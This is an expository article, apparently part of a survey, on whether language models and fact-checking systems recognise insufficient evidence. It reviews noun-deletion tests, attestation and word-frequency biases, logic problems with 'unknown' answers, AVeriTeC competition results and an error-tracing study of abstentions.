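Here *s*₀ is accuracy on the intact text, *s*₁ is accuracy after the deletion and *c* is chance accuracy, which is 33.3 percent for three labels. An *R* of 100 means no loss, and an *R* of 0 means accuracy fell to chance. RoBERTa scored 87.8 percent on intact MNLI items and 72.8 percent without nouns, so *R* = 100 × 39.5 ÷ 54.5, or 72.

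The table compares MNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models, which leaves fewer easy cues.

| Model | *R* on MNLI | *R* on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on the task) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
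| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 |

Every model that answered directly kept a larger share on MNLI than on ANLI. The two OLMo models differ in size but were trained on the same data, and they kept similar shares, so size made little difference.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This is weak evidence that reasoning changes the pattern, because Grok answered only 400 items per task. Sampling error alone could move its MNLI figure by about 13 points either way, so its true gap could be as large as Mistral Large 3's.

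### Shortcuts or memorised items

Models may have kept so much of their performance on MNLI after the nouns were removed because they had been trained on its items and still recognised them. They may also have used cues in the remaining words, such as "not", which is common in contradictions.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first looked for signs of memorisation. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could search it for text from the tests. They found the premises of 72 percent of the items in ANLI's first round, but of only 21 percent of MNLI items. Yet models did not hold up better on ANLI, as they should have if having seen the premises protected them. Within each dataset, the four open models also lost about as much performance on items whose premises were in the training data as on the rest.

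To test this more directly, the researchers made 368 new items. Most premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which no model under test could have seen. Two other language models wrote hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known cues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the labels matched. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

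| What remained of the text | *R*, MNLI style | *R*, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50 to 75 | 37 to 57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42 to 59 | 62 to 74 |

Deleting the nouns reduced accuracy less on the MNLI-style items than on the other items in all eight language models. Deleting small words such as "not" and "never" instead reduced it more on the MNLI-style items in all seven models tested. Reliance on those small words explains both results, but memory of old test items cannot explain either.

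The new items are limited because most were labelled by only one volunteer and the hypotheses without the cues were longer. The cues explain only part of the performance that survived, because models still kept 37 to 57 percent of their performance on items written to avoid the cues. Some of that may come from other cues, and some from pairs whose labels can be correctly inferred from the remaining words.

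### The right answer once the nouns are gone

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mark each answer against the label of the intact pair, but deleting the nouns can change the correct label, as deleting a phrase did in SufficientFacts. In the committee example, the intact hypothesis contradicts the premise. The shortened pair states only that something approved something and that something did not approve something. These may be different things, so a strict reader would answer "neutral". In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the shortened items difficult or impossible to label.

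This limits what we can conclude from *R*. Suppose nouns were essential to every pair in a balanced test. A model with perfect judgement would always answer "neutral", match a third of the original labels and get an *R* of 0, the same as a model that chose labels at random. A model with a high *R* would be good at guessing the original labels.

The drift towards a single answer needs the same caution. Muse Glimmer gave its most common answer to 63 percent of MNLI items when the text was intact and to 96 percent when the nouns were removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose from 52 to 87 percent. The researchers treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each label's average score across all items before choosing the highest-scoring label. This correction, which they call centring, raises DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* on MNLI from 22 to 49.

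Centring removes the model's bias towards one answer, but if that answer was "neutral", part of the bias is what a careful reader would do. The published shares do not identify which answer the model favoured. The centred figure measures how much information about the original label remains in the model's scores, while the uncorrected figure is closer to what a user would see.

A high *R* therefore shows mainly that the words left in a benchmark still predict its labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also conclude that such experiments measure the benchmark as much as the model. A high *R* does not show that models cannot draw the inferences, since each of the eight language models correctly labelled at least 93 percent of the new items that were intact and lacked the cues. To measure guessing, researchers would have to ask people to relabel the shortened pairs, then count how often models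 give a decisive verdict on pairs that people find unsettled.

### Remembered facts and familiar words

A model may also accept a hypothesis because the same claim appeared in its training data. "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", since a company can own a service it built itself. A model trained on text about the purchase may answer "entailment" anyway.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. They first asked each model, without giving it a premise, whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted the hypothesis as "attested" if the model called it true. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which no longer entails the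 hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas.

With random premises, GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3 percent of the attested hypotheses and 18.8 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Some of these answers were correct by accident, because 9.6 percent of the random premises did entail the hypothesis.

An instruction to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. GPT-3.5's rates fell to 39.0 and 17.6 percent, so it became slightly more cautious overall but relied on memory about as much as before.

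Memory also helped GPT-3.5 reach many of its correct answers. When the researchers replaced the names in valid inferences with other well-known names, the share that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3 to 55.3 percent. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". The inference is equally valid for Helsinki and Granny Smith apples, but a model has no memory of Helsinki exporting apples to help it.

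These models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 showed the same weakness in a smaller test. Some newer, indirect evidence comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who gave five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, yes-or-no biomedical questions without the accompanying evidence. The models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance. As the evidence became less complete, most of them increasingly answered "yes" to questions whose correct answer was "no". This shows that current models can answer without evidence, but because they were only permitted to answer "yes" or "no", it doesn't show that they would refuse to say the evidence was insufficient.

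A related bias involves word frequency. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that in several datasets, the verbs in entailed hypotheses tend to be more common than those in their premises. This is because general words are usually more common than specific ones, and inference often runs from the specific to the general, such as from "whispers" to "talks".

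But the pattern is only a tendency. In an invented example, the premise is "The committee scrutinised the plan" and the hypothesis is "The committee liked the plan". The hypothesis has the more common verb, but the premise leaves open whether it is true. Cheng and colleagues separated the test pairs where word frequency points to the right answer from those where it points to the wrong one. They scored models by AUC, which measures how well a model separates entailments from other pairs. Perfect separation scores 100 and guessing scores about 50.

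| Model | Frequency helps | Frequency misleads | Helps, after training | Misleads, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The last two columns show results after further training on valid inferences. Training helped almost only on pairs where relying on frequency already gave the right answer. The three smaller models had mostly come to rely more on the frequency pattern, which a developer looking only at the overall score would mistake for better reasoning. The pairs where frequency is misleading may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap between columns does not measure only the bias. The study includes only one model larger than 8 billion parameters, and none from after early 2025.

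### Two texts assumed to describe the same thing

SNLI pairs the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" with the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose "contradiction". This label is right only if both sentences describe the same scene, an assumption encouraged by SNLI's use of photo captions.

The assumption leads to errors when the premise comes from a search. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took claims from FEVER and VitaminC and retrieved Wikipedia sentences from pages other than the one that settles the claim. They kept pairs that a RoBERTa model had classified as "entailment" or "contradiction", then labelled 1,143 of them by hand. Of these, 905 were neutral, and only 66 were contradictions and 37 entailments.

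One claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits. The retrieved sentence reported possible deposits of rare-earth elements at an unnamed place. RoBERTa answered "contradiction", although the sentence has no bearing on Welsh coal.

The other 135 pairs were ambiguous. For example, the claim that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001 was paired with a sentence stating that "he" made his debut in 2009. The sentence refutes the claim if "he" is Khan, but a system cannot determine that from the sentence alone.

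In tests on the pairs that were not ambiguous, the model T5-large recognised 22 percent of the neutral pairs after training on SNLI alone, 42 percent after MNLI and 67 percent after ANLI. Training on a mixture of five datasets gave 54 percent, and 84 percent of that model's "contradiction" answers were wrong. Removing training pairs labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" whose sentences shared few words raised recognition of neutral pairs to 69 percent. The removed pairs probably had those labels only because annotators assumed that both sentences described the same scene.

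Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the only large language model in the study, recognised 90 percent of the neutral pairs but was often wrong when it chose another label. The published percentages imply that 67 of its 106 "contradiction" answers and 23 of its 53 "entailment" answers were wrong. The paper's abstract gives a rate of false contradictions above 80 percent for both kinds of model, but by these counts Gemini's was 63 percent.

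These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary search results, because the researchers kept only pairs on which RoBERTa had given a decisive verdict, and most of those verdicts were unwarranted. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is an old model, so the study does not show how common the error is now. Most of the wrong verdicts were contradictions, which the false support rate would miss. The prompt for a test that uses retrieved text should state whether the model may assume that both texts describe the same thing.

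### "Unknown" in logic problems

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, tested models from 2025 and 2026 on logic problems with provable labels. The 2,880 problems are split equally among "true", "false" and "unknown", and need 5 to 20 steps of deduction. A program generated each problem in logic, and a language model put it into English. A theorem prover then checked that the label still held when the English was translated back into logic.

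The "unknown" problems use two kinds of gap. In one, the premises show that at least one of several alternatives is true, but not which. The other resembles the earlier example, where every librarian has a key and Dana has a key, but Dana may not be a librarian.

| Model | "Unknown" problems answered correctly | "False" problems answered "unknown" | "True" problems answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
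| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.0% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.1% | 13.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 92.0% | 87.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 83.2% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 76.6% | 25.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 30.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.2% | 27.1% | 22.2% |

The two strongest models made few mistakes of any kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also on a high reasoning setting, gave a decisive verdict on a quarter of the problems whose correct answer was "unknown". Failure to recognise "unknown" is therefore not a general limit of recent models, but at least one still had this problem.

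Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored well in the first column but poorly in the second, because it answered "unknown" so often that fewer than half of those answers were right. Reasoning corrected this and slightly improved its recognition of real gaps. But in AbstentionBench, the models trained to reason abstained less often when they should have. In the test here, "unknown" is a named answer that a model can work out from the premises, while AbstentionBench's ordinary prompts often did not mention abstaining.

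Zheng and colleagues trace many wrong "unknown" answers to unfinished reasoning. Models tend to work forwards from the premises, and when they reach neither the conclusion nor a contradiction, they answer "unknown". In one problem, the premises rule out any animal that builds nests, has webbed feet and lacks stripes. GPT-5.4 missed the chain of reasoning that shows this and concluded that such an animal was possible. Ling and colleagues also found that models chose "unknown" on problems that the premises settle.

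Another error in the study involves outside knowledge. The premises state that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "true", using the fact that Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2ⁿ − 1, are odd. The recorded label is "unknown" because the premises don't define the term. That label is debatable, since readers are normally allowed to use the meaning of a word. Zheng and colleagues had told the translating model to choose independent properties, but these two are not independent.

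*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) gives a rule that can help distinguish an "unknown" justified by the premises from one that reflects the model's own uncertainty. If a conclusion is unknown, its negation must be unknown too, whereas the negation of a true conclusion is false. A researcher can therefore ask the model about both. If the model answers "unknown" to the claim about the nest-building animal but "true" to the claim that no such animal exists, its answers are inconsistent. The check needs no answer key, but it doesn't catch a model that wrongly answers "unknown" both times.

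A model that can recognise that a conclusion does not follow may still rely on it in a longer argument. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models and found that the models often write proofs containing steps they reject when shown the same steps alone.

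## What models do in fact checking

In fact checking, a system usually has to search for evidence before it judges a claim. It may find the deciding passage and still answer "insufficient", or miss the passage and guess the right verdict, and a score for verdicts alone hides both failures. The difficulty of recognising claims with insufficient evidence also depends on the search. In one direct comparison, a model recognised three quarters of these claims when it searched a few dozen selected sentences, but only about a fifth when it searched all of Wikipedia.

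### Real claims in the AVeriTeC competitions

AVeriTeC's four labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". One claim with the last label is that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4 percent in 2018.

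*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the dataset's builders check that the recorded evidence justifies the label. One annotator reads a published fact-check, writes questions and answers about the claim, and chooses a verdict. A second annotator sees only the questions and answers and also chooses a verdict. If the verdicts differ, two more people repeat the process, and the builders discard the claim if those two also disagree. A claim labelled "not enough evidence" has therefore passed a check by someone who had not seen the fact-check.

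The same researchers run a yearly competition in which a system gets credit for a correct verdict only if it also retrieves enough of the reference evidence. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report that none of the seven systems scored above 0.1 on either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" claims. That round allowed only open models that could run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim.

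The 2026 round had no such limits, and its claims combined text with images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three leading teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Overall scores were higher, but scores on claims with insufficient evidence were not much better.

| Round | Insufficient claims | Winner's overall score | Winner's score on insufficient claims | Best score on insufficient claims |
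|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, text | 42 of 1,000 | 33% | 10% | 10% |
| 2026, text and images | 21 of 352 | 55% | 0% | 19% |

The organisers' simple baseline got the best score in the last row, although it came last overall. It got credit for about 4 of the 21 claims, so the ranking on this label means little. Conflicting evidence was even rarer, with 17 claims in 2025 and 7 in 2026, and no system got credit for more than two of them.

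Low scores on so few claims could have several causes. Refuted claims made up 72 percent of the 2025 test and 78 percent of the 2026 test, so a team could raise its score by favouring "refuted". Some teams in 2025 never predicted the two rare labels. The evidence requirement probably also lowers scores more on claims with insufficient evidence because, as in FEVEROUS, they have no deciding passage to find.

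A smaller comparison from 2025 avoids the evidence requirement. Evaluators, most of them from the competing teams, read the evidence the systems had retrieved and chose a verdict based on it. The table shows what the systems answered in each case.

| Evaluators' verdict on the retrieved evidence | System: supported | System: refuted | System: not enough evidence | System: conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
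| Supported | 80% | 12% | 2% | 6% |
| Refuted | 13% | 77% | 6% | 4% |
| Not enough evidence | 30% | 41% | 24% | 5% |
| Conflicting | 24% | 65% | 6% | 6% |

The systems agreed with the evaluators on more than three quarters of the supported and refuted cases, but on only a quarter of the insufficient ones. The figures are rough, since the percentages imply that there were just 37 insufficient cases. They are still better evidence of guessing than the official scores, because the evaluators judged the same text that the systems had used.

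The label a system assigns may have little to do with what the evidence says. To save time, one team's system assigned "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" by measuring how similar the retrieved text was to the claim, without using its language model. It scored zero on both labels.

### "Insufficient" with the evidence in view

The opposite error is to answer "insufficient" when the evidence settles the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, published in November 2026, traces such errors through a whole system. The researchers took 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, whose claims were written to mislead fact-checking systems. A small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, judged the retrieved passages. A program then checked each verdict against a set of rules and changed it to "not enough information" if it broke one.

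At first the system searched only small collections built from the annotators' evidence. A single search retrieved all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still labelled 34 supported or refuted claims insufficient, although the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the rules had changed a decisive verdict to insufficient on the other 18.

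One of the 18 is the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. The model correctly reasoned that this refutes the claim, but then gave its verdict as "supported". The program found no passage to support that verdict, so it replaced it with "not enough information". Someone who saw only the final answer would conclude that the system had failed to find or understand the evidence.

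| What produced "insufficient" | Claims |
|---|---|
| **Rules overturned the verdict** | **18** |
| The verdict contradicted the model's own reasoning | 5 |
| The verdict was right, but the model had marked no passage as matching it | 3 |
| A check on who said what withheld the verdict | 8 |
| The model declared a conflict without passages on both sides | 2 |
| **The model abstained** | **15** |
| It did not infer a verdict from an incompatible property | 5 |
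| It left an unusual paraphrase unresolved | 2 |
| It did not accept evidence about the claim's origin as a refutation | 4 |
| It did not do a calculation or make an evaluation | 4 |

The split between 18 and 15 comes directly from the saved replies. Claude proposed the finer categories, which nobody checked independently.

The check on who said what did the most damage. It ran whenever a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", and it wrongly counted "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a reporting verb. Seven of the ten verdicts it withheld were correct. Across all the AVeriTeC claims, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. They made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims.

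Errors like the Labor Day one are simple to fix by having a program take the verdict from the model's marks on the passages. This would have given the right answer in all five cases of this kind, because the model had marked the passages correctly.

The model's abstentions are harder to call errors. For example, annotators decided that a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film refuted the claim that it is a horror film. The model abstained, which is defensible because a film can be both. As with "Shakira is Canadian", the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Stating in the prompt which inferences count would probably resolve some of these cases.

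Larger models abstained too. When the researchers gave ten models from eight families identical passages, the final answer was "insufficient" on 17 to 82 of the 215 supported or refuted claims, with the lowest count for the 9-billion-parameter model. Of the 476 abstentions, 391 were the models' own answers and 85 came from the rules, although this comparison left out the check on who said what. The researchers didn't verify that these passages were sufficient, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

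### The same claims with all of Wikipedia to search

The researchers then repeated the test with the full collections, which for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 meant 5.4 million Wikipedia pages instead of about 50 selected passages. They kept the model, the prompt and the amount of text the model could read the same.

The larger search did not change the overall number of correct answers on supported and refuted Wikipedia claims, which stayed at 101 of 128. On claims labelled as having insufficient evidence, correct answers fell from 24 to 6 of 34 in FEVER and from 25 to 8 of 31 in FEVER 2.0. Nearly all the new errors were verdicts of supported or refuted.

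The small collections had made most of these claims easy. For 39 of the 65 insufficient claims, they held nothing on the claim's subject. For the other 26, they happened to contain sentences recorded for a related claim. Separating the two groups gives:

| What the system could search | Insufficient claims recognised |
|---|---|
| Small collection with nothing on the subject | 38 of 39 |
| Small collection with sentences from a related claim | 11 of 26 |
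| All of Wikipedia | 14 of 65 |

The model could detect missing evidence when every passage was off-topic, but did so much less often when the passages were related. Qiu and colleagues found the same contrast between easy and hard items in purpose-built tests, whereas here it arose from an ordinary search.

Some of the new verdicts may be correct, because a full search can find evidence that FEVER's annotators missed. The researchers did not check how many of the 48 decisive verdicts had such evidence, so the drop from 49 to 14 correct answers is an upper limit on the increase in guessing.

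More searching brought only a small improvement. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the model with a single search recognised 67 of the 238 that had insufficient evidence. When the model chose its own searches, it recognised 90, using nearly nine model calls per claim. It also did worse on supported and refuted claims, so it may simply have been more inclined to label any claim as having insufficient evidence.

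### A formula that discards "neutral"

Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested models on 2,035 scientific claims, 1,025 of which had insufficient evidence. They used a program to pick the five most relevant sentences from each claim's source document, then gave those sentences to a version of DeBERTa trained on natural language inference and to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

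DeBERTa mislabelled 978 of the 1,025 insufficient claims, 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted. Most of the fault lies in the formula that combined its judgements. For each sentence *i*, DeBERTa gives a probability of entailment (*e*ᵢ), contradiction (*c*ᵢ) and neutral. The formula weights the first two by the sentence's relevance *r*ᵢ and adds them up:

*S* = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ*e*ᵢ and *C* = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

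The verdict is "supported" if *S* ÷ (*S* + *C*) is at least 0.52, and "contradicted" if *C* ÷ (*S* + *C*) is at least 0.52. These two shares leave out the neutral probability and always add up to 1, so the system can answer "insufficient" only when the first is between 0.48 and 0.52.

For one insufficient claim, 97 percent of DeBERTa's weighted probability was neutral, meaning that the sentences didn't settle the claim. The system still answered "supported" because its formula ignores the neutral probability, and entailment had a 0.551 share of the remaining 3 percent. In 61.5 percent of the 978 errors, more than 90 percent of the probability was neutral.

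The researchers left "neutral" out because, if one sentence proves a claim and the other four are irrelevant, an average over all five would look neutral. But they chose the formula and its threshold on 166 claims that were all supported or contradicted, so ignoring "neutral" carried no penalty. They rejected an alternative that took the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities among the five sentences and required at least 0.5 for a decisive verdict. It would probably have answered "insufficient" to the claim above, and it also lets a single strongly supporting or contradicting sentence decide the verdict. A builder should include claims with insufficient evidence in the data used to choose such settings.

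The language models read all five sentences together and did far better:

| Model | Insufficient claims recognised | False support rate | Supported claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa with the formula | 5% | 44% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 3% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 6% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 17% | 82% |

Qwen3's success comes partly from overusing the insufficient label, which it also gave to a third of the supported claims. All the insufficient claims in the dataset come from CliniFact, a collection of claims about clinical research, and all the contradicted ones come from SciFact, so the scores reflect differences between the two sources as well as between the labels. CliniFact's insufficient claims may also be easy ones.

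Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried a safety rule that gave a decisive verdict only when DeBERTa and the language model agreed, and answered "insufficient" otherwise. With Qwen3 as the language model, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. Like the rules in the error-tracing study, it produced "insufficient" answers that were not judgements about the evidence.

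### Claims with one false condition

Many claims combine several conditions, and a model may check only the most prominent one. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. One trial was open only to Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. The false claim about this trial gave the disease and tumour size correctly, but said that women could enrol regardless of geographic or ethnic background.

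The researchers compared such claims with simpler false ones from existing datasets, where the most prominent detail is wrong. Models had to accept or reject each claim.

| Model | Trials: true claims accepted | Trials: simple false claims rejected | Trials: multi-condition false claims rejected | Charts: true claims accepted | Charts: simple false claims rejected | Charts: multi-condition false claims rejected |
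|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 94% | 89% | 56% | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 92% | 86% | 53% | 95% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86% | 87% | 74% | 76% | 87% | 61% |
| o4-mini | 86% | 91% | 77% | 79% | 88% | 63% |

All eight commercial models in the study did worse on the multi-condition claims. Liu and colleagues conclude that models check the most prominent condition and accept the claim if that one holds. This fits the errors but doesn't describe every answer, since the models still rejected most of the false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did best on the multi-condition claims partly because they rejected so many claims, including nearly half of the true ones about charts.

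Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently improve their performance. Explaining how the facts fit together did help, so the models seem to have more trouble combining facts than finding them.

The study defines a false claim as one where the evidence contradicts at least one condition, so its false claims are refuted rather than unsettled. One of the researchers checked each claim and kept 583 of 685. Most of the discarded claims went beyond the source without clearly contradicting it, and a test for insufficient evidence would need claims like these. The study therefore measures whether models miss a contradiction, not whether they notice that a condition lacks support, although a model that checks only the prominent condition would presumably miss both.

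The answer options blur the distinction further, since "reject" covers both refuted and unsettled claims. If the trial document did not mention nationality, the claim about ethnic background would be unsettled, but the correct answer under the study's strictest prompt would still be "reject".

### Silence read as refutation

That prompt follows a closed world assumption, under which a claim fails if any part lacks support. Another prompt in the study, which the researchers call open world, rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. With only two answers available, each rule turns silence into a verdict, as the claim about the library's Sunday opening shows:

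| Evidence | Closed world, two answers | Open world, two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open every day, 10 to 5" | Accept | Accept | Supported |
| "Closed Sundays and public holidays" | Reject | Reject | Refuted |
| Leaflet on the story hour and café | Reject | Accept | Insufficient |

Rejecting a claim for lack of support can be sensible, for example when an editor decides whether to print it. But reporting that rejection as "refuted" is a mistake, because readers will conclude that the library is closed on Sundays. In the evaluators' comparison from the 2025 competition, the systems answered "refuted" in 15 of the 37 cases with insufficient evidence and "supported" in 11. The large share of refuted claims in AVeriTeC may have encouraged the "refuted" errors.

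A prompt can guard against the mistake by asking for a positive reason to refute:

*List each condition in the claim. For each one, quote the words in the text that establish it or rule it out, or write "not stated". You may combine several passages. Answer "refuted" only if the text rules out at least one condition. If it rules out none but any condition is "not stated", answer "insufficient". Answer "supported" only if the text establishes every condition.*

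The list also makes it harder for the model to check only the most prominent condition. Permission to combine passages matters because, in the error-tracing study, the rules overturned two correct verdicts that depended on combining two passages. If a source is meant to be complete, as a railway timetable is, the prompt should include that information.

Nobody has yet tested this wording, and prompts have limits. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to apply the closed world rule, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones. Asking it to list the conditions first did not remove the trade-off.

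The consistency check for logic problems can also show whether a model still treats missing evidence as evidence against a claim. A model is doing this if, given only the leaflet, it answers "refuted" both to the claim that the library is open on Sundays and to the claim that it is closed on Sundays.

### Missing counter-evidence and leaked fact-checks

Someone who checks a new rumour has to find the evidence, whereas a test can supply it. In their 2022 paper, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych say realistic evidence must be sufficient to settle the claim and must not come from the fact-check itself. They argue that evidence about misinformation rarely meets both conditions, because a new false story usually lacks counter-evidence, and once someone has checked it, a search returns the fact-check or pages that repeat its verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* notes that Glockner and colleagues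 found such leaked evidence for most of the misinformation claims in one dataset built from web searches.

When professional fact-checkers lack counter-evidence, they often trace a claim to its origin instead, as they did with the sharks and the vaccine. Models may not treat this as refutation. In four of the 15 cases where the model in the error-tracing study abstained, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators had chosen "refuted", but the model answered that the passages did not address the event itself. Both positions are defensible, because a satirical origin removes the reason to believe a story without proving that the event never happened. The instructions should therefore state whether such an origin is enough for "refuted".

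AVeriTeC's builders tried to meet both of Glockner and colleagues' conditions by using only evidence that was online before the claim appeared. Even so, evidence that exists may be hard to find without the fact-check as a guide. Akhtar and colleagues give the results of different searches for the same 20 claims:

| What the search used | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 of 20 |
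| Questions written by a model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the queries used to build the competition's collection | 19 of 20 |

The annotators wrote their questions with the published fact-check in front of them. The organisers also added the annotators' sources to the collection that most teams searched. The competition therefore tests whether a system can pick out evidence that someone has already found, which is easier than checking a rumour from scratch.

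Leaks can also get past a date filter. During the 2024 competition, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that the collections for some claims contained fact-checking articles about those claims. They removed the articles and released a new version, but scores from that round may be too high for the affected claims.

Missing evidence can lower a model's score, and leaked evidence can raise it. Suppose a test has 100 false claims, all labelled "refuted", and a search that excludes leaked fact-checks finds deciding evidence for 40 of them. A model that judges evidence perfectly answers "refuted" 40 times and "insufficient" 60 times, so its accuracy is 40 percent. If leaked fact-checks settle another 50 claims, the same model scores 90 percent. A program that always answers "refuted" scores 100 percent in both cases.

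Something close to the first case happened in the error-tracing study. Of the 99 AVeriTeC claims whose annotations cite a web page, 60 had at least one cited page missing from the full collection. The system gave the recorded verdict on 38 percent of those 60 claims, compared with 33 percent of the claims whose cited pages were all present. Some of the matching verdicts on the 60 claims may rest on other good sources, and some may be guesses. An "insufficient" answer marked wrong may also have been right for the passages the model received. On the full set of 100 AVeriTeC claims, always answering "refuted" would have matched the recorded verdict 66 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the system.

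Answers may also leak through training, if the model has already read the fact-check. Cao and colleagues compared claims from before and after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. The winning system, which used that model, scored 53 percent on the older claims and 73 percent on the newer ones, so there is no sign that memory raised its score. But only 22 claims came from after the cutoff, and newer claims may be easier to research.

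A test of a complete fact-checking system should therefore record two labels for each claim: the verdict that fact-checkers eventually reached, and what the retrieved passages establish. Annotators would have to assign the second label again for each system, because each retrieves different passages. A sample of a few hundred claims would be enough to estimate how often a system guesses, and its final answers could still be compared with the first label to measure how often they were correct.
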